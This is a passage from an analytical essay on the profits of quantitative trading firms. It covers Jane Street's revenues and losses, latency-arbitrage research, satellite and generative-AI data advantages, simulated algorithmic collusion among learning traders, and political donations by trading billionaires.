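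Medallion's advantage has lasted exceptionally long, however. Harvey thinks its secrets survived because the fund is so profitable that staff stay at the firm, but expects rivals to work out the algorithms eventually. Outsiders can't tell whether Medallion has had a single three-decade head start or has stayed ahead only because Renaissance kept improving it, in which case rivals would have caught up within a few years if the firm had stopped.

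### What other investors can lose

Since trading profits come mostly from other traders, their total depends on how much those traders are willing to lose. Kenneth French estimated a similar amount in *The Cost of Active Investing* (2008). He added up the fees, expenses and trading costs that investors pay in the US share market, and subtracted what they would pay if everyone held the whole market. From 1980 to 2006, the difference averaged 0.67 per cent of the market's value a year.

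On a market worth 30 trillion dollars, that rate gives about 200 billion a year, and on a market of 60 trillion it gives 400 billion. In 2018 Medallion would have earned 7.6 billion on 10 billion of capital, about 4 per cent of the 200 billion. One firm could become immensely rich on a small part of these gains, but even all of them together are well under 1 per cent of investors' wealth each year.

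The estimate is only a rough ceiling. It leaves out money that one investor loses to another's better forecast, because these gains and losses cancel out across the market. It also covers only US shares, while quantitative firms trade bonds, currencies and options around the world. But it reflects a real limit on this channel, because investors who lose too much by trading can buy an index fund, which holds the whole market and trades little, and a firm with a better forecasting tool can't take much from people who rarely trade.

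### The rise of the market makers

Some of the most profitable quantitative firms today are *market makers*, which continuously offer to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. For example, a market maker that buys a share at $99.99 and sells it at $100.01 earns 2 cents. The risk is that someone who knows the price is about to rise will buy at $100.01 just before the share reaches $100.50. Better predictions help a market maker change its offers in time.

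Jane Street, a New York firm with about 3,500 employees, is the largest quantitative trading firm. Anirban Sen of Reuters reported in April 2026 that it took in $39.6 billion of net trading revenue in 2025, or about $11 million per employee, compared with JPMorgan's $35.8 billion. Its rivals Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading each took in about $12 billion. Jane Street's revenue in 2023 was $10.6 billion, according to The Star's *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (2024).

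These firms are taking market share from banks. Non-bank trading firms earned 114 billion dollars in 2025, up 45 per cent from 2024, while banks earned 260.7 billion from trading, up 13 per cent, according to Crisil Coalition Greenwich figures reported in Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). These growth rates imply that the non-bank share of the total rose from about 25 to 30 per cent in one year.

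The market's concentration depends on which firms are counted. If Crisil's total and the leaked revenues cover the same activities, Jane Street has 35 per cent of non-bank revenue and its two rivals have 11 per cent each. If no other firm is larger than those rivals, the HHI is between about 1,400 and 1,900, a range that extends from moderate concentration to just above the threshold for high concentration. Jane Street has become the largest trading business on Wall Street, but when banks are included its share falls to 11 per cent and the HHI is below 1,000.

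Profits grew even faster in 2026, although less evenly.

| Firm | Quarter | Revenue (billion dollars) | Same quarter a year earlier | Net profit | Profit as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | First, 2026 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 64 per cent |
| Hudson River Trading | Second, 2026 | 11.4 | under 2.9 | 7.4 | 65 per cent |
| Citadel Securities | Second, 2026 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 45 per cent |
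| Virtu Financial | Second, 2026 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 24 per cent |

The Jane Street results come from a later report by Sen, and the year-earlier figure comes from the half-year total in Capital Brief's *Jane Street beats JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs*. The other sources are Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* and *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*, Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities’ Second-Quarter Trading Revenue Slumps 8.4%* (2025), and Chmiel's *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips* (2026).

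Only Virtu, which is publicly traded, publishes its accounts. The rest of the table comes from leaks. The Star points out that such firms' results often emerge when they are trying to borrow, which is when they most want to look successful. The leaks are also inconsistent. Reuters reported that Jane Street's first-quarter revenue was up more than 40 per cent on a year earlier, but the 2025 figures imply that it more than doubled.

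Virtu's results show that fast trading software is not enough to make a firm exceptionally profitable, even when markets are favorable. In a record quarter for its larger rivals, Virtu's revenue rose by 19 per cent, but its profit fell by 2.7 per cent because its costs rose by almost 30 per cent.

### Gains on AI companies and the loss of July 2026

Jane Street's $39.6 billion in revenue, often called trading revenue, includes gains on long-term investments, as *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) confirms. Reports don't give the amount of those gains. The firm invested early in the AI developer Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Revenue rose from about $6.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, a figure calculated from the published totals, to $15.5 billion in the fourth. *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street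 Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) doesn't link the increase to any single cause, although it reports that rising valuations of private companies were lifting profits.

Industry-wide figures have the same problem. Of the 114 billion dollars that non-bank firms earned in 2025, Hedgeweek attributes only 30.2 billion to market making. The other 84.3 billion came from trading and investing with the firms' own money, a category that includes both trades based on forecasts for the next few minutes and stakes in start-ups held for years.

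Jane Street's investments fell in July 2026, and the firm lost about 15 billion dollars, its first losing month in about a decade. It had put money into Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded to invest in AI companies. The fund had borrowed heavily, and when AI shares fell, its lenders demanded more collateral and it had to sell most of its shares to Citadel. The fund lost 65 per cent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year through September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

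Sen (2026), in *Exclusive-Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, attributes all of the loss to the hedge fund, whereas Doherty and colleagues attribute part of it to the fund and part to bad bets on Asian shares. The latter account seems more likely. If Jane Street's stake fell by 65 per cent, it would have had to be worth about 23 billion dollars beforehand for the stake alone to lose 15 billion.

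The July loss helps distinguish the firm's forecasting from its investments. Turner Batty, a Jane Street partner, wrote in an internal note that the firm had kept improving its short-term trading strategies and that this trading "seems more profitable than ever". By mid-August the firm had still earned more than 40 billion dollars of trading revenue that year. If that total includes the July loss, the firm earned about 55 billion in the rest of the period. Batty was reassuring staff during a bond sale, so he isn't a neutral source, but the figures are at least consistent with a very profitable trading business alongside a much riskier investment portfolio.

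Later results are hard to judge. *Jane Street more than doubled its Nvidia stake last quarter, filings reveal* (Chittum, 2026), published on 12 November, still quoted the August revenue total. According to a regulatory filing, Jane Street held 23.8 million shares in the chip maker Nvidia at the end of September, worth 5.44 billion dollars, up from 11.8 million shares three months earlier. Nvidia's shares then fell by nearly 13 per cent in five days in November. If Jane Street had kept all the shares and made no offsetting bets, it would have lost about 700 million dollars. But such filings leave out bets on falling prices and anything the firm did after September, so it may have lost much less or made money.

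### Capital, volatility and machine skill

Capital is an advantage in trading. Jane Street has never taken outside capital, so its owners keep the profits and can reinvest them in larger positions. The firm also issued $14.6 billion of bonds in August 2026, just after its worst month, to replace older debt and finance technology and new strategies. A rival with identical forecasts but a tenth of the capital would earn about a tenth as much, until Jane Street reached its capacity limit. Bank regulation has also helped trading firms, which took over some of the banks' business after regulators restricted the risks banks could take following the 2008 financial crisis.

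Large price swings increase trading and widen the gap between buying and selling prices, which raises revenue even if the software doesn't improve. There were many such swings in 2025, after President Trump's tariff announcements, and in 2026, with the war in Iran and sharp moves in AI shares. The banks traded in the same markets, so comparing the firms with them roughly allows for this effect. If non-bank revenue had grown by 13 per cent in 2025, as the banks' did, it would have reached about 89 billion dollars. The other 25 billion dollars the firms earned must come from something else, such as gains on private investments, business won from banks, more capital or better predictions. Crisil doesn't know whether the firms' revenue has risen permanently or is at a temporary peak.

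Jane Street's steadiness before July 2026 may be the best sign of skill. If each month had carried a 10 per cent chance of a loss, the odds of going ten years without one would have been about 1 in 300,000. Volatile markets and stakes in AI companies could explain high revenue, but they would be an unlikely explanation for such regular profits. Many small, largely independent gains would easily produce that regularity, as in the coin-toss example.

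Even steady profits don't show how much a firm's model contributes. A market maker with average forecasts could earn money every month if it had low costs and enough customers. Jane Street has direct access to more than 200 trading venues and has spent 25 years building its pricing tools. To measure what the model adds, a firm would have to trade the same amount of capital in the same markets with and without it. Firms can run such tests privately but have little reason to share the results with competitors.

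Hudson River's head of AI, Iain Dunning, said the firm would have dramatically more computing capacity in 2027. This suggests that the firm expects better models to pay for themselves. It could also mean that every firm has to spend more just to keep up, in which case much of the gain will go to the suppliers of chips and data centres. Higher revenue also doesn't necessarily leave more for the owners, because costs can rise too, as Virtu's have.

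### The Indian case against Jane Street

A trader can also profit by moving a price instead of predicting it, and revenue figures don't separate the two kinds of profit. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, accused Jane Street of moving the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, for profit. SEBI made the accusation in an interim order, before hearing the firm's side.

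According to SEBI, Jane Street bought large quantities of the banks' shares and futures in the morning to push the index up, while building up options that would pay if the index fell. It then sold the shares later in the day. Such a scheme can be profitable despite losses on the shares if the options are a much larger bet. SEBI put the unlawful gains at 48.4 billion rupees (about 503 million dollars) and barred the firm from trading in India until it deposited that sum.

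Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares moved regardless of the firm's trading and rose when it sold (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also relies on two earlier investigations, by the National Stock Exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department, which it says found no evidence of manipulation. Both covered January 2023 to April 2024, while SEBI's order runs to March 2025 (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). They are therefore relevant to much of the alleged conduct, but not to the last eleven months.

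The tribunal has not yet reached the main question. Jane Street argues that it needs full trading records for its defence, including who was on the other side of each trade. SEBI replies that it has already handed over everything it relied on, and that the other traders' identities are irrelevant because it doesn't accuse them of colluding. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal finished hearing this dispute on 21 October 2026 and will rule later. SEBI lifted the ban after Jane Street deposited the money, but as of early October the firm had not resumed trading in India.

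Even if SEBI proves its whole case, the alleged gains could not explain Jane Street's rise. They equal only about 1.3 per cent of the firm's 2025 revenue, and the firm would have made them over more than a year. The case matters more because it suggests that, in a small market, a firm with enough capital may be able to move the prices its software is supposed to predict.

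## Studies of individual trades and of simulated traders

Records of individual orders show which advantage produced a gain and who paid for it much more clearly than a firm's accounts do. The most detailed studies of these records are about speed, a simpler advantage than a better forecast. Other studies examine private data and AI tools, but their evidence is less direct.

### How a latency-arbitrage race works

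*Latency arbitrage* is profiting from public news by reaching an out-of-date price before others do. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, and a market maker on the second is offering to sell it at £100.01. Heavy buying on the first exchange then pushes the price there to £100.05, while the old offer briefly remains on the second. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, while other firms send orders to buy at £100.01. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a buyer's message arrives first, the buyer gets a share worth about £100.05 for £100.01, and the market maker loses about 4 pence.

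Speed gives market makers limited protection when their rivals are just as fast. If one of ten equally fast firms has an outdated offer in the market, the other nine will try to take it before that firm can cancel it, and one of them will succeed nine times out of ten. To cover such losses, market makers leave a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, so everyone who trades with them pays more.

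The same thing happens between assets whose prices move together. When futures on the S&P 500 share index jump in Chicago, firms race to trade the funds that track the index. They have built microwave links between trading centres and rented space next to the exchanges' computers to save a few millionths of a second. The race requires little forecasting, since every competitor can see which way the price should move.

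### Races on the London exchange

Researchers long had trouble measuring these races because ordinary exchange data leave out orders that arrive too late. Such orders change neither the list of standing offers nor the list of trades, so a race among five firms looks like a single ordinary trade.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) solved this problem by using the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, including its replies to firms whose messages had arrived too late. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the data. The roughly 2.2 billion messages cover shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest UK-listed companies, on 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

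The economists counted a race when at least two participants went after the same offer within a window of at most half a thousandth of a second, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been fewer than four a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The margins were so small that in about 4 per cent of races, small random delays inside the exchange let the later message win. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22 per cent of its trading volume.

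The average race was worth only about £2, and around a fifth of races lost money for the winner. But the top three firms won about 55 per cent of the races (21, 18 and 15 per cent each), and the top six won 82 per cent. The same firms also lost most often, because they entered most of the races. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of roughly 1,300 for race wins, a level that US authorities would call only moderately concentrated. The index understates how hard it was for other firms to compete, since ten firms won at least 90 per cent of the races.

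The data also show who traded with whom. In the table, a firm "takes" when it accepts someone else's standing offer and "supplies" when someone else accepts the firm's.

| Group | Races won (per cent) | Race volume taken (per cent) | Race volume supplied (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the top six, which mostly take | 54 | 57 | 11 |
| The other two of the top six | 28 | 22 | 31 |
| Everyone else | 18 | 21 | 58 |

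In about a third of all race volume, the first group took offers from participants outside the top six. In another sixth, it took offers from the other two leading firms, so even very fast market makers lost substantial amounts.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races cost other traders about half a basis point, or roughly 50 pence on a purchase of £10,000. This adds up to about £60 million a year in the UK. Scaling this up by trading volume gives about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic increased trading, the estimate is $7 billion. These global figures assume that races elsewhere are about as profitable as in London.

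Five billion dollars is a lot for a handful of firms, but it is less than a twentieth of the $114 billion that non-bank trading firms earned in 2025. The estimate leaves out futures, bonds, options and currencies, but races in those markets would have to be worth seven to ten times as much as races in shares for latency arbitrage to explain even half of those earnings. Most of the firms' income therefore probably comes from other sources, such as forecasting, ordinary market making or investments. The firms also have to spend part of what they make from races on staying fast.

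### Speed rank and revenue

The London study covers only nine weeks, too short to show whether the same firms stay ahead. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) followed 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. They measured a firm's speed by how soon it placed a new trade after someone accepted one of its standing offers, using the fastest 0.1 per cent of its reactions.

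A firm's revenue was explained by its rank in speed rather than its absolute speed. If one firm reacts in 10 microseconds and its nearest rival in 12, the first wins. If both then spend money to halve their times, the first still wins and neither has gained anything. The five fastest firms, and especially the single fastest, earned much more than the rest. They didn't earn more per krona traded, which suggests that they were no better at judging trades but got to more of them.

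Faster firms might also be better run, so the economists looked for a change in speed that had a separate cause. In March 2011 and September 2012, the Stockholm exchange offered faster *co-location*, which lets firms place their computers beside the exchange's own. Firms that rose in the speed ranking after these upgrades increased their revenue relative to firms that fell. This is good evidence that speed itself matters, but it is weaker than random assignment would provide, because firms chose whether to buy the upgrade, and those that did may have been improving their trading in other ways at the same time.

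Revenue and trading volume were no less concentrated at the end of the five years than at the beginning, even though new firms entered and the leaders became much faster. The entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. Firms that performed better than others also tended to stay ahead. An earlier version of the study found similar concentration in US share-index futures between 2010 and 2012.

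A rival can match today's fastest system fairly soon, but by then the leader may have a faster one. A series of short technical leads can therefore keep one firm ahead for years, as long as it keeps paying for the next improvement.

Two firms with forecasting tools that give different results can both profit, because they make different trades. But if their forecasts agree, they will want the same trade at the same moment, and the faster firm will get it. The owner of an excellent model may therefore also need to be fast.

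Both studies are old for a business in which firms now measure some advantages in billionths of a second. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed, still relies on the 2015 London data for the frequency and cost of races. It is unclear whether the same few firms still win these races.

### Batch auctions

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges replace continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for a fraction of a second and then match them all at a single price. Orders that arrive early in the interval would have no priority over later ones.

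In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel the old offer at £100.01. If it didn't, firms that wanted the share would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards £100.05. The market maker would then receive most of the 4 pence it loses under continuous trading. A tiny speed advantage would help only when news broke in the last instant before an auction.

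Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent. They get this figure by dividing the half basis point that races cost by the average cost of trading immediately, which was just over 3 basis points. The estimate comes from a model and excludes any new costs of batch auctions.

The closest thing to a full-scale trial of batch auctions is Taiwan's move away from them. The Taiwan Stock Exchange held batch auctions about every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Citadel Securities compared Taiwan with Hong Kong in *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) and concluded that the switch increased trading and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Citadel Securities is a market maker with an obvious interest in the answer, but Lee and colleagues (2026), whose results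 Aldridge reports, also found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and more accurately priced. Other economists, who compared Taiwan with a control group, found the opposite, with market makers losing more to better-informed or faster traders, offering fewer shares and charging more.

The Taiwanese evidence can't settle the matter. The switch came during the worst weeks of the pandemic's market turmoil, when trading costs were changing everywhere. Five seconds is also a very long time between batch auctions, since prices can go badly out of date while traders wait. An exchange that held several auctions a second might mostly avoid this problem and still prevent most of the races.

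Lee and colleagues found that faster traders captured more of the gains after the switch, and that individual investors in smaller companies lost more. A change in trading rules can apparently make a market work better on average while moving money towards the firms with the best technology.

European exchanges run batch auctions alongside continuous trading. The European regulator found that 99.9 per cent of orders in these auctions followed a price from another market, so the auctions provide little evidence of how a whole market would work without continuous trading.

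### Satellite counts of parked cars

Private data resemble an exclusive AI system more than speed does, because they let a trader know something that others don't. Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks to see how busy his shops were. In 2011 the company RS Metrics began selling the same kind of information to investors. Software counted the cars in satellite images, and people checked the counts.

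Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, studied these data for 44 large US retailers and about 67,000 of their shops from 2011 to 2017. For each retailer, they compared the share of parking spaces in use each quarter with the share a year earlier. At Target, for example, the share fell from 26.94 per cent in the third quarter of 2015 to 26.37 per cent a year later, a decline of about 2 per cent. Such changes helped predict sales, and falls were a stronger signal than rises.

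They then tested a simple strategy of buying shares, just before retailers report their results, in those whose car parks have filled up most and betting against those whose car parks have emptied most. Over the three days around the reports, the first group beat the expected return by 1.66 per cent and the second fell short of it by 3.10 per cent. The combined gain was 4.76 per cent, or 4.73 after fees for borrowing shares.

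*Short sellers* borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. In the five trading days before a retailer with emptier car parks reported bad news, short sellers borrowed many more of its shares, while individual investors were buying them. Individual investors couldn't follow the short sellers' lead because the public received figures on short selling only twice a month and after a long delay.

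To test whether the satellite data caused this, Katona and colleagues compared the change at retailers after the satellite service began covering them with the change at similar retailers without coverage. After coverage began, short sellers became better at anticipating bad results and individual buyers became worse. Trading in the shares also became more expensive around the reports. Prices became more accurate only gradually, as more investors adopted such data.

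The data cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, not including the cost of analysing them. A fund that paid 500,000 dollars and used the strategy four times a year would recover that cost with about 2.6 million dollars on each side of the bet, if its own trades didn't move prices. A private investor with 10,000 dollars on each side would gain less than 2,000 dollars a year and couldn't afford the data. The price therefore excludes nearly all individuals, but many hedge funds can afford the data and compete with one another. A fund that owned the satellite system and refused to sell the data would face less competition.

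This evidence has some weaknesses. RS Metrics chose which retailers to cover, and the method for identifying individual investors' trades is sometimes wrong. The researchers also had no list of subscribers, so they looked at how groups of investors traded to infer who used the data.

Shu reports in *Dividend Policy in the Era of Big Data* that Zhu (2019) found satellite data made prices more accurate and insider trading less profitable. Executives who once knew more about their own sales than anyone else had lost part of that advantage to hedge funds. Shareholders could gain from this even if individual traders lost to the funds.

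### Funds that adopted generative AI

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that the hedge funds that relied most on ChatGPT did better than the rest. They did so even though ChatGPT is a general system that any investor can use, and so by itself should give no fund a lasting advantage.

Funds seldom disclose what software they use, so the researchers inferred it from the funds' trades. They gave ChatGPT transcripts of companies' conference calls with investors and recorded its assessments. They then checked whether those assessments helped explain which shares a fund bought and sold, after allowing for ordinary financial data. By this measure, 21 per cent of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022, over 40 per cent in 2023 and nearly 60 per cent in 2024.

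Hedge funds in the top quarter for reliance on AI earned 2 to 4 per cent a year more than those in the bottom quarter, after adjusting for risk. The May 2025 version by Sheng and colleagues put the difference at 1.8 to 3.5 per cent. Trades that agreed with ChatGPT's assessments earned 2.57 per cent a quarter, compared with 0.35 per cent for trades that disagreed.

The gains went mostly to large, older and more active hedge funds, especially those that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT came out. Small and young hedge funds had no significant gains, nor did other kinds of investment companies. This fits Teece's account of complementary assets, in which, when many people have a tool, the profit goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce. Size also matters because the cost of AI staff is largely fixed. An extra 3 per cent a year is worth 300 million dollars to a fund of 10 billion,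 but only 3 million to a fund of 100 million, which might not cover a good team's salaries.

One weakness of the measure is that a fund whose analysts read the transcripts carefully could reach the same conclusions as ChatGPT without using it. Goyal (2025), in slides on *Generative AI and Asset Management*, called measurement the study's biggest challenge but thought the solution clever and reasonable. The measure is more credible because it rose sharply after 2022 and because fund managers' answers to a survey matched it fairly well.

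Hedge funds may not be the only funds that can benefit from AI. Zhang (2024), in *Do Mutual Funds Benefit from the Adoption of AI Technology?*, measured adoption by hiring and found that mutual funds with more AI staff outperformed those without any because they picked better shares. The two results are compatible if the gains come from skilled staff and better systems rather than from access to a chatbot.

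These studies cover early tools, in a period when many funds had none. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, an advantage shrinks as more traders acquire it, so the gain may already be smaller for funds that only use tools anyone can buy. A fund that builds better tools on top of the public models could keep its advantage longer.

### Simulated traders that learn to hold back

The gains described so far come from outperforming competitors, but AI traders could also profit by competing less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a version of Kyle's model, a market in which large orders move the price. Two traders know what an asset is worth and choose how much of it to trade.

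Suppose the asset is worth 112 dollars, everyone else expects 100, and each 1,000 units bought raise the price by a dollar. If the two informed traders compete, each buys 4,000 units, the price rises to 108, and each earns 16,000 dollars. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises to 106, and each earns 18,000. But either could cheat and earn 20,250 by buying 4,500, which would leave the other with 13,500. Human traders would usually need an agreement to keep from doing this.

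The simulated traders used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. Each trader keeps a score, Q, for every order size in every situation. After each trade it updates the score of the order it chose:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × M)

M is the best score available in the next situation. The learning rate, α, is the weight given to the latest result, and ρ is the weight given to future profit. In the main simulations, α was 0.01 and ρ was 0.95. The traders first tried many order sizes at random, then increasingly chose whichever had the highest score. They couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

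In a market with little random trading, the simulated traders ended up about three quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel. In the example, each would earn about 17,500 dollars instead of 16,000. Dou and colleagues report profits about 10 per cent above the competitive level. Even a perfect cartel of two would gain only 12.5 per cent in the example, because two competitors already limit their trading quite a lot. Ten traders could triple their profits by forming a cartel, but it would be much harder to sustain.

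The traders held back for two reasons, depending on the market. When there was little random trading, they learned to punish cheating, and the threat of punishment made cheating unprofitable. If the price moved too far, suggesting that someone had bought too much, both traded aggressively, which reduced everyone's profit. To test this, the researchers waited until the traders had finished learning and then added an unexpected outside order that moved the price. The traders punished each other for two periods and then returned to smaller orders.

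When there was a lot of random trading, the traders could no longer tell from the price whether anyone had cheated, so punishment couldn't work. They still held back, but because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large order loses a lot of money through bad luck, the trader gives it a very low score, stops choosing it, and never discovers that the loss was bad luck. Good luck has no lasting effect, because the trader repeats the order and its score gradually falls to its true level. Both traders therefore abandon large orders over time and settle on small ones. Dou and colleagues call restraint enforced by punishment "artificial intelligence" and restraint caused by this learning flaw "artificial stupidity".

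In both cases, the extra profit comes from other investors. With punishment, these are mainly investors who trade on price alone, without considering what others might know. With the learning flaw, they are mainly the random traders. Prices also become less accurate, because informed traders who hold back reveal less of what they know.

### From simulation to real markets

Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, and real markets differ from their simulations. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to stabilize. During normal US trading hours, that would take between 3 and 8,500 years at one trade a second, or between a day and about 8 years at one trade a millisecond. Firms could train their software faster in a simulated market, but it would then learn to cooperate with simulated rivals rather than with the secret systems it would later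 trade against. The simulated traders also know exactly what the asset is worth before they trade, while real traders rely on forecasts that may be wrong.

The main simulations have two informed traders with identical software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026) notes that nearly all simulations of algorithmic collusion likewise use identical algorithms, mostly with two firms, while laboratory experiments with people show that collusion gets harder as the number of firms grows. Some apparent collusion also occurs because the software hasn't tried enough alternatives, a flaw that a competent firm would have every reason to fix.

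However, better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Giving the simulated traders a longer memory strengthened collusion through punishment. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) links above-competitive results to memory in more advanced systems too. There is substantial evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in ordinary product markets, but comparable evidence from financial markets is lacking.

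Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement and the simulated traders have none. The distinction is important in law, where the traditional test is whether competitors agreed or communicated, but the investors on the other side lose the same amount either way.

Exclusive systems may be less prone to collusion than shared ones. If many firms build on the same underlying model, their software is more likely to react in the same way, which makes collusion easier. A firm with a secret and much better system could instead profit by trading more aggressively than its rivals until they improved their own. But when Dou and colleagues let the traders choose how sophisticated their learning should be, both often settled on less advanced methods, even though either could have earned more for a while by upgrading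 alone.

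## What owners of trading firms did with their wealth

Trading profits have made a few owners some of the largest political donors in the United States. Ken Griffin of Citadel and Jeff Yass of Susquehanna International Group together gave about $210 million in the 2024 election cycle. Their donations are imperfect evidence of the effects of specialist systems, because Citadel also employs many human portfolio managers and part of Yass's fortune comes from an early investment in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

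### Political donations

An individual can give a federal candidate only 3,500 dollars per election, according to *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026). *Super PACs*, which campaign independently of candidates, can take donations of any size, and most of the money described below went to them and similar groups.

| Donor | Main source of wealth | 2024 cycle (million dollars) | Share of 15.9 billion (per cent) | 2026 cycle (million dollars) | Relative to 12 billion (per cent) |
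|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Cars and rockets | 291.5 | 1.8 | 445.5 | 3.7 |
| Miriam Adelson | Casinos | 148.3 | 0.9 | 66.1 | 0.6 |
| Richard Uihlein | Packaging supplies | 143.5 | 0.9 | 142.0 | 1.2 |
| Ken Griffin | Trading | 108.4 | 0.7 | 32.3 | 0.3 |
| Jeff Yass | Trading | 101.1 | 0.6 | 109.0 | 0.9 |

The donation figures come from OpenSecrets, which compiles federal filings, as reported in Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* and MarketWatch's *These 10 megadonors have spent a total of $1 billion* (2026). Griffin's figure for 2026 runs only to about 1 October and comes from Hedgeweek's *Citadel founder-backed super PAC spends $4.9m in Florida Senate race*. The percentages are rough. Those for 2024 use a total of 15.9 billion dollars, the record for federal election spending set in 2020. Quartz reported before the 2024 election that spending was expected to exceed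 that record, so the true shares are probably somewhat lower. The 2026 total comes from Greenwood's *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (2026) and covers only advertising.

Trading fortunes don't stand out for the share that goes to political donations. Griffin donated 32.3 million dollars, about 0.06 per cent of his 57 billion, and Musk donated 445.5 million, about 0.05 per cent of his 874 billion. *Billionaires Buying Elections* (Welch 2026), written for a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, puts the average for 170 billionaire families at 0.04 per cent. On these figures, a donor's influence depends much more on the size of the fortune than on how the donor made it.

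The share can be far larger in state races. Spotlight PA (2024) analysed about $60 million of donations and spending in Pennsylvania's 2024 state races. A committee funded almost entirely by Yass supplied $13.4 million of it, or 22 per cent.

The owners of one system can want different things, as those of Renaissance Technologies did. In the 2016 cycle its founder, James Simons, gave roughly 25 million dollars to Democrats, and Robert Mercer, then co-chief executive, gave about as much to Republicans. Each sum was about 0.4 per cent of the 6.5 billion dollars spent on federal elections. Simons died in May 2024. Neither family is among the ten largest donors of 2024 or 2026, so each gave less than 42.4 million dollars in 2024 (under 0.3 per cent of the total) and less than 35.4 million to outside groups in 2026.

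Mercer's most effective political spending may have been investments rather than donations. He put at least 10 million dollars into the news site Breitbart and a reported 15 million into Cambridge Analytica, a company that sold voter targeting. Steve Bannon, who ran Breitbart, and Kellyanne Conway, who had led a Mercer-funded super PAC, took over Donald Trump's campaign in August 2016. The Mercers had backed Ted Cruz in the primaries, but Trump could use the people and organisations they had funded. It is much less clear that the targeting software helped. Britain's data regulator concluded in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used widely available methods.

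### What campaign money buys

These owners could afford to spend much more. Jane Street's profit in the first quarter of 2026 would have paid for about 86 per cent of that cycle's political advertising. In 2003, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there is so little money in American politics, given how much government decisions are worth. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, and that donations buy few votes in Congress. In roughly three quarters of the 40 or so studies they reviewed, donations had no significant effect on those votes or the opposite of the expected effect. Legislators' party and beliefs explained most votes.

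The 2026 results fit this view. Billionaires favoured Republicans by more than two to one, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Cameron reports that Yass and his wife were the largest backers of Vivek Ramaswamy, who lost the race for governor of Ohio by 52 per cent to 45. Similarly, in 2022 Griffin gave 50 million dollars to a candidate for governor of Illinois who finished third in the Republican primary.

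Donors often spend most where their side is in trouble, so their losses don't prove that the money had no effect. In two weeks of September 2026, a super PAC that Griffin supports accounted for 87 per cent of all spending in Florida's Senate race. Kopecki (2026), in *Super PAC backed by hedge-fund billionaire Ken Griffin spends $5 million*, describes the spending as part of a scramble to defend seats that Republicans had once considered safe. It is equally easy to give donations too much credit for a win, since candidates who are likely to win attract them.

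Steven Levitt got around both problems in 1994 by studying US House races in which the same two candidates met more than once. The candidates' appeal stayed roughly the same, so changes in spending could explain changes in the vote. An extra 100,000 dollars, in 1990 prices, gained a candidate about a third of a percentage point at most. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that leaflets, calls and visits persuaded almost nobody in general elections. Advertising has more effect in races where voters know little about the candidates. In 2022, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television advertising had larger effects in state and congressional races than in presidential ones. A donor's money is therefore more likely to affect the result of a race for Pennsylvania's legislature than a presidential race.

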